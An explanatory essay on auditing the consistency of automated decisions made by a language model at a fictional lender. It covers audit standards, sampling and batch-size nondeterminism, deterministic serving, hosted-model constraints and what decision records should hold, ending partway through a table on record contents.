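# Consistency of automated decisions in AI systems: what auditors mean by it and why it is hard to evidence

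## What auditors mean by consistency and why they rely on it

In an audit, an independent person collects evidence about a claim, measures the claim against a stated standard, and reports a conclusion to people who could not easily check it themselves. The best-known audits cover companies' yearly financial statements, but auditors also examine how well organisations run their own processes. Many of those processes now contain automated decisions, which are outcomes for individual cases, such as approving or declining a loan, that a system produces without a person deciding them. An auditor who relies on such decisions assumes that the same case, under the same conditions, gets the same outcome. That assumption was easy to support for conventional software, but it is harder to support for language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce text in reply.

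Auditors call the standard they judge against a criterion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Its *AS 2201* (2007) requires an auditor who gives an opinion on a company's internal control over financial reporting to apply the same recognised framework that management used for its own evaluation. US securities rules require a framework whose makers put it out for public comment. If management and the auditor each had a private idea of what "effective" means, readers would learn nothing from the opinion. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence but less than certainty.

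A control is a step that an organisation relies on to prevent or catch errors. It can be manual, as when a manager signs every loan above a certain size, or automated, as when a program blocks a payment that matches no order. A control can fail because its design is flawed, even if everyone follows it perfectly, or because a good design is not carried out properly. Auditors use a test of controls to find out whether a control worked in practice over a period. The international rules for these tests are in International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 330, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes a national version, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022). The UK standard requires auditors to back up what staff tell them with other procedures, such as inspecting documents,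 watching the control at work, or performing it again independently.

An auditor also cannot conclude from good results that the process behind them was sound. Under both standards, finding no errors in the accounts is not evidence that the controls worked. A lender's borrowers may mostly repay because its approval process is careful or because the economy is strong.

Some controls depend on others. Suppose a supervisor reviews a weekly report of sales that exceed customers' credit limits. The review is useful only if the report is complete, which requires that nobody has tampered with the program that compiles it. General IT controls help prevent such tampering. They cover changes to programs, access to systems, and the day-to-day operation of the computers, and every automated control depends on them.

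### One lender, two programs

The example from here on is a fictional lender that receives 60,000 loan applications a year, about 240 every working day. Applicants upload payslips, bank statements and a letter from their employer. A language model reads these documents alongside the lender's written credit policy and returns one of three outcomes: approve, refer or decline. Referred applications go to a human underwriter. Approvals and declines take effect without human review.

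The model's output is both a business decision and a control, because nothing else keeps loans that breach the credit policy off the lender's books. The auditor wants to rely on that control for the whole calendar year.

The lender also has a much older program that calculates interest. It multiplies the balance by the annual rate and the number of days, then divides by 365. For a balance of 12,000 at 9% over 30 days, the result is 88.77. The auditor reads the formula, does the calculation separately, gets the same result, and is nearly finished. A careful auditor might also test a case with a missed payment if the program treats those differently, but wouldn't run the first loan ten more times to check that the result stays the same.

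Now suppose the auditor submits one loan application to the language model and gets "approve", which the credit policy supports. It is much less clear what this one result shows about how the model would decide the same application tomorrow, or the 59,999 others.

### Four things "consistent" can mean

In its narrowest sense, consistency means that an application submitted twice under identical conditions should get the same outcome. A system that always behaves this way is deterministic. Conditions are identical when the input, model version, instructions, settings, hardware and any retrieved documents are all the same.

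ISA 330 uses "consistency" more broadly. Under paragraph 10 of the FRC's text, the auditor must gather evidence of how the organisation applied a control at relevant times during the period, how consistently it did so, and through which people or means. Paragraph 11 requires the auditor to test the control for the time they intend to rely on it. The concern is that the control may have lapsed for part of that time. If a manager must sign every large loan, for example, the auditor would check whether this happened in August, when half the office was on holiday, as it did in March.

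In a third sense, consistency means treating similar cases alike. Two applicants might have the same income, debts and repayment history, but one applicant's bank issues statements as neat tables and the other's as scanned letters. Most people would expect the same decision for both. It is hard to say which differences should count, and running either file again would not reveal that problem.

The last meaning, used in European law, is steady performance over a system's life. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It requires the level of performance to stay steady, but does not require the system to give a particular applicant the same answer twice. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are on the Act's high-risk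 list, so the duty would apply to the fictional lender if it lent to consumers in the EU, though not yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, including credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

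An auditor who has good evidence for one of these meanings of consistency can easily report it as evidence for another. Suppose the lender's logs show that all 60,000 applications went through the model and that no employee bypassed it. A similar finding for the interest program would almost be enough to show that the rule was applied consistently, because running the program is the same as applying the rule. For the language model, the finding shows only that the lender used the model on every application. If the model can approve a file in the morning and decline the same file in the afternoon, the applicant's result depends on when the model was run, even though the lender applied its control every time.

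Conversely, a model could return the same outcome for every file on every repetition and still treat the neat tables more leniently than the scanned letters. Another model could maintain its level of performance, getting 94% of its decisions right in every month of the year, while the files it gets wrong change from one run to the next.

In the rest of this discussion, "consistency" on its own refers to repetition, meaning that the same case, under identical conditions, gets the same outcome. Consistency across similar cases and over time also matters and needs separate tests, but the auditor's traditional shortcut depends on repetition, as explained below.

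Consistency, in any of the four meanings, does not guarantee accuracy or fairness. If the interest program divided by 360 instead of 365, it would charge 90.00 on the loan above every time, and to everyone with the same balance and rate, but it would be wrong on every loan. A rule that declined every applicant from a certain district would also be fully repeatable, and repeating it would not reveal the unfairness.

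Inconsistent decisions can reveal errors, though, which gives consistency some of its value as evidence. Suppose the credit policy permits exactly one right outcome for each file. Whenever two runs of the same file disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. So if two runs disagree on 4 files in every 100, at least 4 of those 200 decisions are wrong, or 2%. Over 60,000 applications a year, that comes to at least about 1,200 wrong decisions, and the auditor can work this out without knowing the right answer for any file. Perfect agreement allows no such calculation, because it is compatible with any error rate.

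This assumption can fail because credit policies leave room for judgement. On a borderline file, both "approve" and "refer" may be defensible. In that case a disagreement does not breach the policy, though the applicant might still object that chance decided the outcome.

### From one test to a whole year

The traditional argument for relying on an automated control runs as follows.

1. The auditor tests the control and finds that it works as intended. This result is the baseline.
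2. A program goes on behaving in the same way as long as its code and its stored data stay the same.
3. Nobody has changed the code or the data since the baseline. The general IT controls, and above all the controls over program changes, supply the evidence for this.
4. Therefore the control worked as intended throughout the period, including all the days on which the auditor tested nothing.

Auditors gather evidence for the first and third steps by testing the control and then reviewing change logs and access rights, sometimes at great length. They do not test the second step, which is the premise that lets them apply the result of one afternoon's test to a whole year. Auditing standards provide this premise as background knowledge about computers.

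In ISA 330, explanatory paragraphs called application material follow the requirements. According to one of these, paragraph A29 in the FRC's version, an auditor may not need to test an automated control more extensively, and can expect it to function consistently unless someone changes the application or the tables and files it uses.

ISA 315 is the companion standard on identifying risks. An appendix to its Australian version, *Auditing Standard ASA 315*, issued by the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), lists the benefits of information technology for a system of internal control. The first is that an organisation can consistently apply predefined business rules to large volumes of transactions. The appendix also describes automated controls as potentially more reliable than manual ones, because they are harder for people to bypass, ignore or override and less prone to simple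 mistakes. The FRC's older *ISA (UK and Ireland) 315*, for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2010, adds that the auditor cannot assume that people apply a manual control consistently. The matching passage in the current appendix keeps the comparison that preceded this statement but no longer includes the statement itself.

The contrast explains a large difference in workload. For a manual control, the auditor must consider how often people perform it, how long the period of reliance is, and how many slips to expect. The FRC's standard gives staff changes, seasonal peaks and ordinary human error as reasons for slips. The auditor therefore tends to test a sample spread over the year. For an automated control, much of the effort goes into checking whether anybody changed the program.

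The PCAOB applies the same reasoning from one year to the next. Because entirely automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure", paragraph .B28 of AS 2201 allows a strategy called benchmarking. Paragraph .B29 lets the auditor rely on such a control for another year without redoing the specific tests from the year before, provided that the auditor confirms that nobody has altered it since the baseline. The general controls over program changes, access and the running of the computers must also work, and tests of them must go on each year. ISA 330 similarly allows an auditor to use evidence from earlier audits for an unchanged control, but the auditor must test the control again at least once in every third audit, and in the current period if it addresses a significant risk.

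Paragraph .B28 justifies benchmarking by the absence of human failure. The same is true of the lender's approvals and declines, which are as fully automated as the interest calculation, with no underwriter to get tired or skip a page. But this does not justify benchmarking the language model, because a process can vary for reasons that have nothing to do with people. The standards treat people as variable and computers as consistent, which was reasonable for an accounts department for several decades. The lender's model does not fit this division, because it is a computer whose answers vary more like a person's.

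The FRC text of the old ISA 315 recommends manual controls where the work calls for judgement and discretion, such as with large or unusual transactions or where errors are hard to define or predict. It recommends automated controls where someone can specify in advance how to perform the control. Deciding from an applicant's bank statements whether their income looks stable calls for judgement, but the lender has automated that decision without first turning it into a predefined rule.

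### Two claims in one premise

A language model is also a program, consisting of code and a very large file of numbers. Someone might therefore object that the second step of the argument should still hold if nobody changes the code or the numbers.

The objection is sound in principle, because a computation gives the same result each time if everything it depends on stays fixed. The dispute is over what has to stay fixed. For the interest calculation, this is only the code, the rate table and the loan data, and general IT controls cover all three. The language model's output also depends on deliberate randomness in how the model chooses its words and on how the provider's machines happen to group incoming requests, and ordinary change controls cover neither. The conditions can therefore change even when the program has not, and the premise as worded in the standards covers only the application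 and its data.

Even if the lender made the model fully deterministic, one test of it would not support conclusions about other cases, as one test of the interest program does. The premise also assumes that a known rule is applied to every case, which auditors rarely need to spell out. When the auditor recomputes interest on one loan, the result is evidence about other loans because the auditor has read the formula and knows that every loan goes through it. Nobody can read a comparable rule from the language model. The lender has a written credit policy, but the policy is an input to the model, and the auditor cannot inspect how the model weighs it against a particular set of payslips as they would inspect a formula. A correct and repeatable answer on one application therefore shows only that the model handled that application correctly.

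So the shortcut assumes repetition (the same case will come out the same way again) and uniformity (other cases go through the same known rule). Both so clearly hold for the interest program that nobody separates them. Both are in doubt for the language model, for different reasons and with different remedies. Running one file repeatedly gives the auditor evidence about repetition but not about uniformity, which requires many different files.

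If the model varied only on a few truly borderline files, an auditor might reasonably treat it like the interest program. The standards don't help auditors determine whether that is so. They would need evidence about the particular system, which they had no reason to seek under the traditional argument.

### A phrase from 2001

The usual phrase for this premise is the "inherent consistency of IT processing", which dates back to at least 2001. In April of that year, the standard-setting board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued SAS No. 94, on how information technology affects an auditor's view of internal control. *IT and the Audit* (2001), a Journal of Accountancy article explaining the standard to practitioners, uses this exact phrase and gives the consistency as a reason why auditors might test less. It adds that once auditors have found that an automated control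 works, they should consider tests to make sure that it continues to work.

The article describes the systems businesses had at the time, which initiated, recorded, processed and reported transactions and kept the general ledger. The phrase was a fair summary of experience with such software, and neither the article nor the later standards argue for it.

*International Standard on Auditing 330*, in the version for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2009, refers to the "inherent consistency of IT processing" in two places. Paragraph A29 gives it as a reason not to test an automated control more heavily. It suggests checking instead that changes to the program go through the proper change controls, that the organisation processes transactions with the authorised version, and that other relevant general controls are effective. Paragraph A31 adds that, because of this consistency, evidence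 that an automated control exists and is in use, together with evidence about the general controls, may also be substantial evidence that the control operated effectively. No auditor would accept that inference for a manual control, because a manager who had the duty to sign may not have signed.

The FRC's UK text of May 2022 omits the stronger passage, marking paragraph A31 as not in current use. Paragraph A29 keeps the premise behind both passages and still opens with the phrase, with "IT application" in place of "program".

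The IAASB is now revising ISA 330. Its *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), a list of technology problems that the standards may need to address, records that stakeholders want more clarity on how auditors should respond to risks from the technology their clients use. The board gave this issue a high priority and assigned it to the project that covers ISA 330. The catalog also cites a survey by the Center for Audit Quality, a US body for the profession, in which one in three audit partners saw companies in their main industry deploying AI in financial reporting or planning to. A separate entry on black-box tools that auditors themselves use raises the question of whether an auditor must always understand how such a tool works or may sometimes judge it by how useful its outputs are. An auditor facing the lender's model has much the same choice.

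The board approved the drafts unanimously in June 2026, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), and published them in August, with comments due by December 15, 2026. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper for Australian readers, summarises the key changes to ISA 330. They include a sharper definition of a test of controls, which emphasises its purpose of obtaining evidence about operating effectiveness, and a clarification that a supporting control, such as a general IT control, can fail without changing the conclusion about the control that depends on it. None of the listed changes concerns the expectation that an unchanged application behaves as before. However, the summary could easily have left out a change to one sentence of application material, so the phrase may not have survived in the draft.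 The board could also still change the wording before it approves the final standard.

Other changes in the draft would make the premise matter more. Today an auditor must test the actual figures for every material class of transactions, however low the assessed risk. The draft would drop that rule. It would also let auditors respond to a risk with tests of controls alone, but only if the inherent risk is not at the higher end, the risk is not a significant one, and the controls bring it down to an acceptably low level. An auditor who took that option for an automated control would not directly test the figures it covers. If the control varied from run to run, nothing else in that part of the audit would be likely to reveal it.

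The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the board has kept rules about particular technologies out of the standards because principles hold up better when technology changes quickly. The policy has clear merit, since rules written for the AI systems of 2023 would already look dated. However, the 2001 phrase fits it badly. Although the phrase reads like a principle, it is a factual statement about how a certain kind of software behaves, and it has stayed in the guidance while a different kind came into use.

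### What the auditor of the lender has to show

The current standards do not require auditors to assume that the language model is consistent. Under paragraph A29, the auditor "may" not need to do more, but paragraph 10 requires evidence of how consistently the organisation applied the control and makes no exception for computers. Under the AUASB's text of ISA 315, the auditor's responsibilities for IT applications and general IT controls remain the same when a client adopts emerging technologies, with artificial intelligence among the examples. The lender's auditor therefore has the same duty as before but can no longer meet it by relying on paragraph A29.

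For the lender, the auditor might test the claim that any application the model decided during the calendar year would have received the same outcome if the lender had resubmitted it under identical conditions. The claim covers 60,000 decisions. It does not cover whether the outcomes were right or fair, which need separate criteria. A single reversal would refute the claim as worded, so in practice the auditor will need to say in advance how much disagreement is acceptable.

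The claim of consistency also depends on what "identical conditions" means, which nobody had to define for the interest program. If the lender runs the same application in March and November and gets different answers, the claim is false only if the conditions were identical on both dates, so someone has to specify what those conditions were.

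## Fixing the conditions: why the same input can give a different decision

For the lender's model, eight things besides the application itself have to be the same in March and in November:

1. the sampling settings, which control deliberate randomness in the choice of words
2. the model version
3. the instructions, including any that the model's provider adds
4. the documents that the system retrieves, and their order
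5. the results of outside tools, such as a credit check
6. the date and time, if the model receives them
7. the numerical precision of the calculation, and the software and hardware that perform it
8. the other requests that the server processes in the same batch

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, the serving software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. The calculation then starts again with that token added to the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, called softmax:

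P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is.

Suppose the lender's model is about to generate the outcome, and only two tokens are possible, "approve" with a score of 2 and "refer" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so "approve" has a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 73%, and "refer" has 27%. Two runs of this application would disagree 39% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the gap between the scores doubles and the probability of "approve" rises to 88%. At temperature 2, its probability falls to 62%.

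Decisions in clear cases also vary, but less often. If the two scores were 6 apart, the less likely outcome would still come up about once in 400 runs at temperature 1. Across 60,000 equally clear applications, about 150 would get the less likely outcome.

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token every time. Another way to remove the randomness is to fix the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random draws. The same seed gives the same draws, but it gives the same tokens only if the scores are also the same.

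### What goes into the model

The model version determines the numbers used to compute the scores, so a new version can change the result for any application. A model's name does not always show which version is running. On September 1, 2026, the experiment in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent 200 requests to each of several hosted models and recorded the model names requested and returned. For one model, both were "mistral-large-latest", a label that a provider can move to a newer version. A new version can also have different default settings. The "effort" setting, for example, controls how much a Claude model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, requests that do not set it ran at high effort on Claude Opus 5 and run at medium effort on Claude Opus 5.5. A lender that had not set effort and changed only the model name would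 therefore have changed the effort level too.

The lender writes instructions for its model, but the company that runs the model may add more that the lender never sees. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions.

Retrieved documents are easier to overlook. The lender's credit policy may be too long to send in full, so a search program picks, say, the five passages that best fit the application. If someone edits the policy or updates the search program, one of those passages may be replaced, and the rule that decided the case in March may be missing in November. The order of the documents also matters, because the model receives everything as one sequence and each score depends on the whole sequence. Putting the bank statement before the payslip changes the input, even though an underwriter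 would call it the same file.

Tool results can change between runs because the facts have changed. If the model requests a credit check, the November check may show a card debt that the applicant did not have in March. "Refer" would then be a correct decision on new facts, and the auditor would not learn whether the system repeats its decisions on the same facts. Storing the March result and supplying it again in November avoids this problem.

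The auditor also has to supply the original date when rerunning an application. If the credit policy requires payslips less than three months old, those in every March application will be too old by November, and a model that refers all these applications is following the policy. The provider's software can also supply the date. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI added an optional setting to its service for building agents that periodically reminds the model of the current time. The same update made the service condense long conversations in the background by default, which may change how much of the earlier conversation is available to the model when it answers.

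### Why temperature 0 is not enough

With all of that fixed and the temperature at 0, a hosted model can still return different texts. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025. The probabilities it returned for the first token fluctuated around an average.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round any sum that needs more. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the problem with a simplified format that keeps three significant digits. Suppose a computer uses that format to add 1,000 + 4 + 4. Adding from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real formats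 keep more digits, but the order still matters. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

The order of addition changes with the size of the batch, the group of customers' requests that a server processes together. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models have many cores that calculate at the same time. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end. A small batch has fewer requests than cores, so fast software splits a single request's sum among several cores and combines the partial sums at the end. In the example, one core adding 1,000, 4 and 4 in order gets 1,000. If one core holds the 1,000 while another adds 4 and 4, the combined result is 1,010.

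These differences rarely matter, because one token usually scores well above the others. But sometimes two are nearly tied. If "and" scores 14.02 and "but" scores 14.01, a rounding difference of 0.02 can put "but" ahead, and at temperature 0 the software picks the token with the highest score. The model then continues from a different text. After "but", the rest of the sentence will probably express a reservation about the applicant, which makes "refer" more likely.

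In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then ran them again on a server receiving six requests per second. The two outputs for each request typically matched for the first few hundred tokens. After the first difference, most pairs stopped matching almost at once.

The lender's output varies because the server processes its request in a batch with other users' requests, and the batch size changes with traffic the lender can't control. Given an identical batch, the server produces identical output. The variation is commonly attributed to chance differences in which core finishes first, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, it got exactly the same result every time.

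Precision also belongs on the list, because storing a model's numbers with fewer digits shifts every score slightly and can reverse near-ties, just as a new order of addition does. A provider can do this to save money, and Chauvin and colleagues warn that some may do so without saying so. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that the number of GPUs sharing a model also changes the order of addition. Serving software can also malfunction, as it did at Anthropic in 2025.

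### One prompt, a thousand runs

The best-known demonstration of the batch effect comes from the same Thinking Machines Lab article. The researchers gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". That difference alone would have produced only two distinct texts. The other 78 came from later differences, so longer answers have more opportunities to diverge.

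The researchers then replaced the calculation routines with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. This second result is more important for an auditor because it shows that nothing else in that setup was varying, and that the variation was a side effect of how the server saved time.

The figure of 80 applies to one model and one open-ended question. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, published the same month, reports tests of 50 runs each on a much smaller model. Each test produced between 1 and 18 different texts, depending on the prompt and the software settings, but always just one with batch-invariant routines.

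### The price of deterministic serving

Batch invariance slows the software down because it can no longer use the fastest routine for each batch. In a Thinking Machines Lab test on one GPU with a small model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the lab's first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one routine. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, which, like vLLM, is a widely used free program for running language models on a company's own servers.

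The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process 11 requests at once. When just one required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and total speed fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their alternative generates text with the faster routines, recalculates it in batches of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token wherever the two results differ. Only requests that need deterministic output are checked. *CoRun* (2026) instead proposes padding the batches so that every calculation has the same shape, however many real requests it contains.

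*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most recent measurements. On servers with four GPUs, the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The highest figures came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. The paper's method keeps the fast routines but stops the batch from determining which one the software uses. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

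SGLang and vLLM now both offer deterministic serving, but it is off by default. SGLang's version also works above temperature 0, using a fixed seed. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as in beta and lists the hardware it supports and the models on which the developers have verified it.

Xin and colleagues confirmed that both modes made the output independent of the batch in their main tests at temperature 0. Above temperature 0, however, SGLang's seeded output changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. A lender that ran its loan decisions and a customer chatbot on the same server could therefore turn on deterministic mode and still get varying decisions. An auditor shouldn't accept the setting as proof. A simple check is to submit the same applications on a quiet server and on a busy one and compare the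 texts exactly.

This lender receives about 240 applications a day, or one every two minutes, so even a tenfold slowdown would probably go unnoticed. It could also keep the batch size at one by processing applications one at a time, which is practical here but would be far too slow for a provider with millions of users. The main obstacle is that the lender would have to run the model itself, or pay someone to run it this way, so it would need a model whose developer lets others download it.

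### Why a scorecard repeats

Many lenders still use scorecards, which award points for facts about the applicant. A simple one might give 40 points for five years in the same job, take away 60 for a missed payment, and approve anyone who scores 600 or more. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to the next question or to an outcome.

A scorecard or a fixed set of questions normally gives the same decision for the same input if nobody changes the points or questions, because neither uses a random draw. If the points are whole numbers, the computer adds them without rounding, so the order of addition makes no difference. With decimals, a rounding error could change the decision only for an applicant almost exactly on the threshold. It would affect one total, whereas one reversed near-tie in a language model changes everything that follows. For the scorecard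 or questions, the main thing that can still vary is the input, for example if the program looks up the applicant's current debts each time.

A scorecard is also an AI system if a company uses machine learning to derive its points from past loans, so "AI" is too broad a label for the problem. For this reason, Annex 22, a draft EU annex on AI in medicine manufacturing, separates deterministic models from others. Retraining would change a scorecard, but ordinary change controls cover this as a traditional program change.

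### What a customer of a hosted model can fix

Suppose the lender uses a model on a provider's servers, as many companies do. The conditions then fall partly outside its control.

| Condition | Can the lender fix it? | Can the lender observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own instructions, the retrieved documents and their order, tool results, the date it supplies | Yes, by storing them and sending them again | Yes |
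| Model version | Until the provider retires it, if the provider offers fixed versions | By name only |
| Temperature and seed | On some models | Only the values it sends |
| Instructions that the provider adds | No | Usually not |
| Precision, software and hardware | No | At most indirectly |
| Other requests in the batch | No | No |

The third row has become less favourable to auditors because the newest models often do not allow the natural first step, setting the temperature to 0. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out temperature and the related settings. On the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, any value other than the default returns an error, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform*. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users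 set the temperature either. Customers may also not know which settings apply by default. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* sent no temperature or seed with its requests and recorded the providers' defaults as unknown, because the providers do not disclose them. The lender should also record such values as unknown, which is more informative to an auditor than an empty field.

Fixing the seed gives little more assurance. OpenAI's documentation promises only a "best effort" to repeat an output when the seed is the same. The service also returns a fingerprint with each answer, a code that changes when OpenAI alters the numerical setup of its servers. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, the documentation says outputs will "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. In *Is the seed parameter getting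 deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user points out that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one of its interfaces and left it out of another.

Providers also retire fixed model versions. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on June 15. Requests to a retired model return an error, so if the lender had used either one in March, an auditor could not rerun a March decision in November, however good the records were.

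An auditor who reruns a stored conversation with Claude Fable 5.2 has to use the lender's account or a linked one. The model returns its reasoning in blocks, which the lender sends back when the conversation continues, for instance after a credit check. According to Anthropic's migration guide, these blocks don't work in any other account. If an audit firm replayed the conversation from its own account, Anthropic's service would drop the blocks and answer anyway. This is easy to miss because the result would look normal even though the input was different.

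Customers can still reduce the uncertainty. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists batching, unannounced model updates and replaced calculation routines as reasons why hosted models vary. Its experiments compared methods only on runs from the same day, used fixed model versions where the provider offered them, and repeated the work on an open model. An auditor can copy the first two precautions. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. An application with a 51% probability for "approve" and 49% for "refer" deserves more repeat runs. A 99% probability is weaker evidence of consistency when the model has written an assessment first, because the assessment may have already determined the decision,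 and another run could produce a different assessment.

"Identical conditions" should mean that the lender holds fixed what it can and lets the rest vary as it does in normal use. If the decision then changes with the traffic, the auditor counts that as inconsistency. A strict reading would hold the batch fixed too. The claim would then almost certainly be true of a model running at temperature 0, but it would be useless because no customer could recreate the conditions. The lender could also call its system consistent even if it had declined an applicant because the server was busy. The lender should record which conditions it fixed and which it let vary, because otherwise a reader will assume the strict reading.

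### Four levels of "the same output"

The auditor must also say whether two outputs have to match in their text, their facts, their decision or the reason they state for it. If the text is identical, the other three match too, but a match in facts, decision or reason doesn't guarantee a match in either of the others. Five invented runs of one application show this.

| Run | Monthly income found | Main reason given | Outcome | What matches run 1 |
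|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | steady income | approve | |
| 2 | 2,400, in different words | steady income | approve | facts, decision, reason |
| 3 | 2,900, counting a one-off bonus as salary | steady income | approve | decision, reason |
| 4 | 2,400 | low debts | approve | facts, decision |
| 5 | 2,400 | unsigned letter from employer | refer | facts |

Suppose an auditor runs one application 1,000 times and gets 80 different texts, as Thinking Machines Lab did with its question about Feynman. All 80 may end in "approve", which means the lender made the same decision every time. Or 79 may end in "approve" and one, which came up 8 times, in "refer", so that 8 of the 1,000 runs would have sent the applicant to a human underwriter. There are 80 texts in both cases, so counting them doesn't show whether the decision changed. The Feynman texts first diverged over whether to say Queens or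 New York City, which is not a factual disagreement, since Queens is part of New York City.

Xin and colleagues tested how often server load changes a model's text and how often it changes the final answer. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of load, with standard settings. For one model, the text changed on 790 problems (60%) but the final answer on only 33 (2.5%). For the other, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. If the lender's decisions changed at the first model's 2.5% rate, the outcome of about 1,500 applications a year would depend on how busy the server was. The lender's rate could well be higher, because a mathematics problem has one right answer, whereas a borderline application can support either decision.

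The first model's overall accuracy hardly moved, from 93.7% to 94.0%, even though those 33 answers changed. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports a similar result for GPT-5, which was run three times on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

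For the lender, the decision is the level that matters, because the claim is about outcomes. The lender's three outcomes are also easy to compare, like the single-letter answers to the multiple-choice questions used in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025). Facts take more work, although a program can compare figures such as income and debts if the model reports them in fixed fields. Reasons are hardest, because someone has to decide whether "irregular earnings" and "income not stable" are the same reason. A fixed list of reason codes would help.

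When the outcome is "decline", the reasons are still worth testing separately. US law, for example, entitles declined applicants to the specific reasons. If one run gives high debts as the reason and the next gives a short work history, the decision is consistent, but the applicant cannot tell what to improve.

Checking whether output texts match exactly is an excellent test of whether the conditions were fixed. If the lender says that it fixed everything, including the batch, and two texts differ, then something was not fixed. Exact matching would be far too strict a standard for the decisions themselves, since most of the 790 changed texts in Xin and colleagues' experiment still led to the same answer.

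The questions that companies ask each other rarely make these distinctions. Risk Ledger's *Where automated decision-making technologies are used* (2024), from a questionnaire that companies use to check their suppliers' security, asks whether testing "with identical inputs" can reproduce the decisions and whether the supplier keeps enough records to identify any variance. A supplier should answer yes if it can review outputs, test whether it gets the expected outcomes again, and keep records of the relevant inputs and outputs.

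The question is sensible, and few questionnaires would have included it for the interest program. But the lender could truthfully answer yes while using a model that changes its decision on 2.5% of applications, because the question is about the ability to test, not the result. It also doesn't specify whether the text, the decision or the reason has to be reproduced. And "identical inputs" is a much weaker requirement than identical conditions. A lender that stored every application and outcome, but not the passages its search program retrieved or the version of the model, would satisfy the questionnaire's wording and still be unable to explain why the same application was approved in March and referred in November.

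## What decision records show and what they leave out

A decision record is whatever the lender stores about one decision. A useful record includes the application, the outcome, every condition the lender can observe, and what people did with the outcome afterwards.

| What the record holds | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Application number, date and time | That a decision happened, and when |
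| The uploaded documents, as the lender received them | Which input the model had, and whether the same file came in before |
| The model name requested, the name returned, and the settings, with unknown values marked as unknown | Under which version the model decided, as far as its name identifies it |
| The lender's instructions and the retrieved passages, in order | Which wording of the credit policy applied |
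| Tool results, such as the credit check | Which outside facts the model had that day |
| The full output, with the stated reasons | Whether the lender carried out the outcome, and whether the income in the output matches the payslips |
| The name of any reviewer, the time, and any change | Who reviewed a referred application, and whether that person overrode anything |

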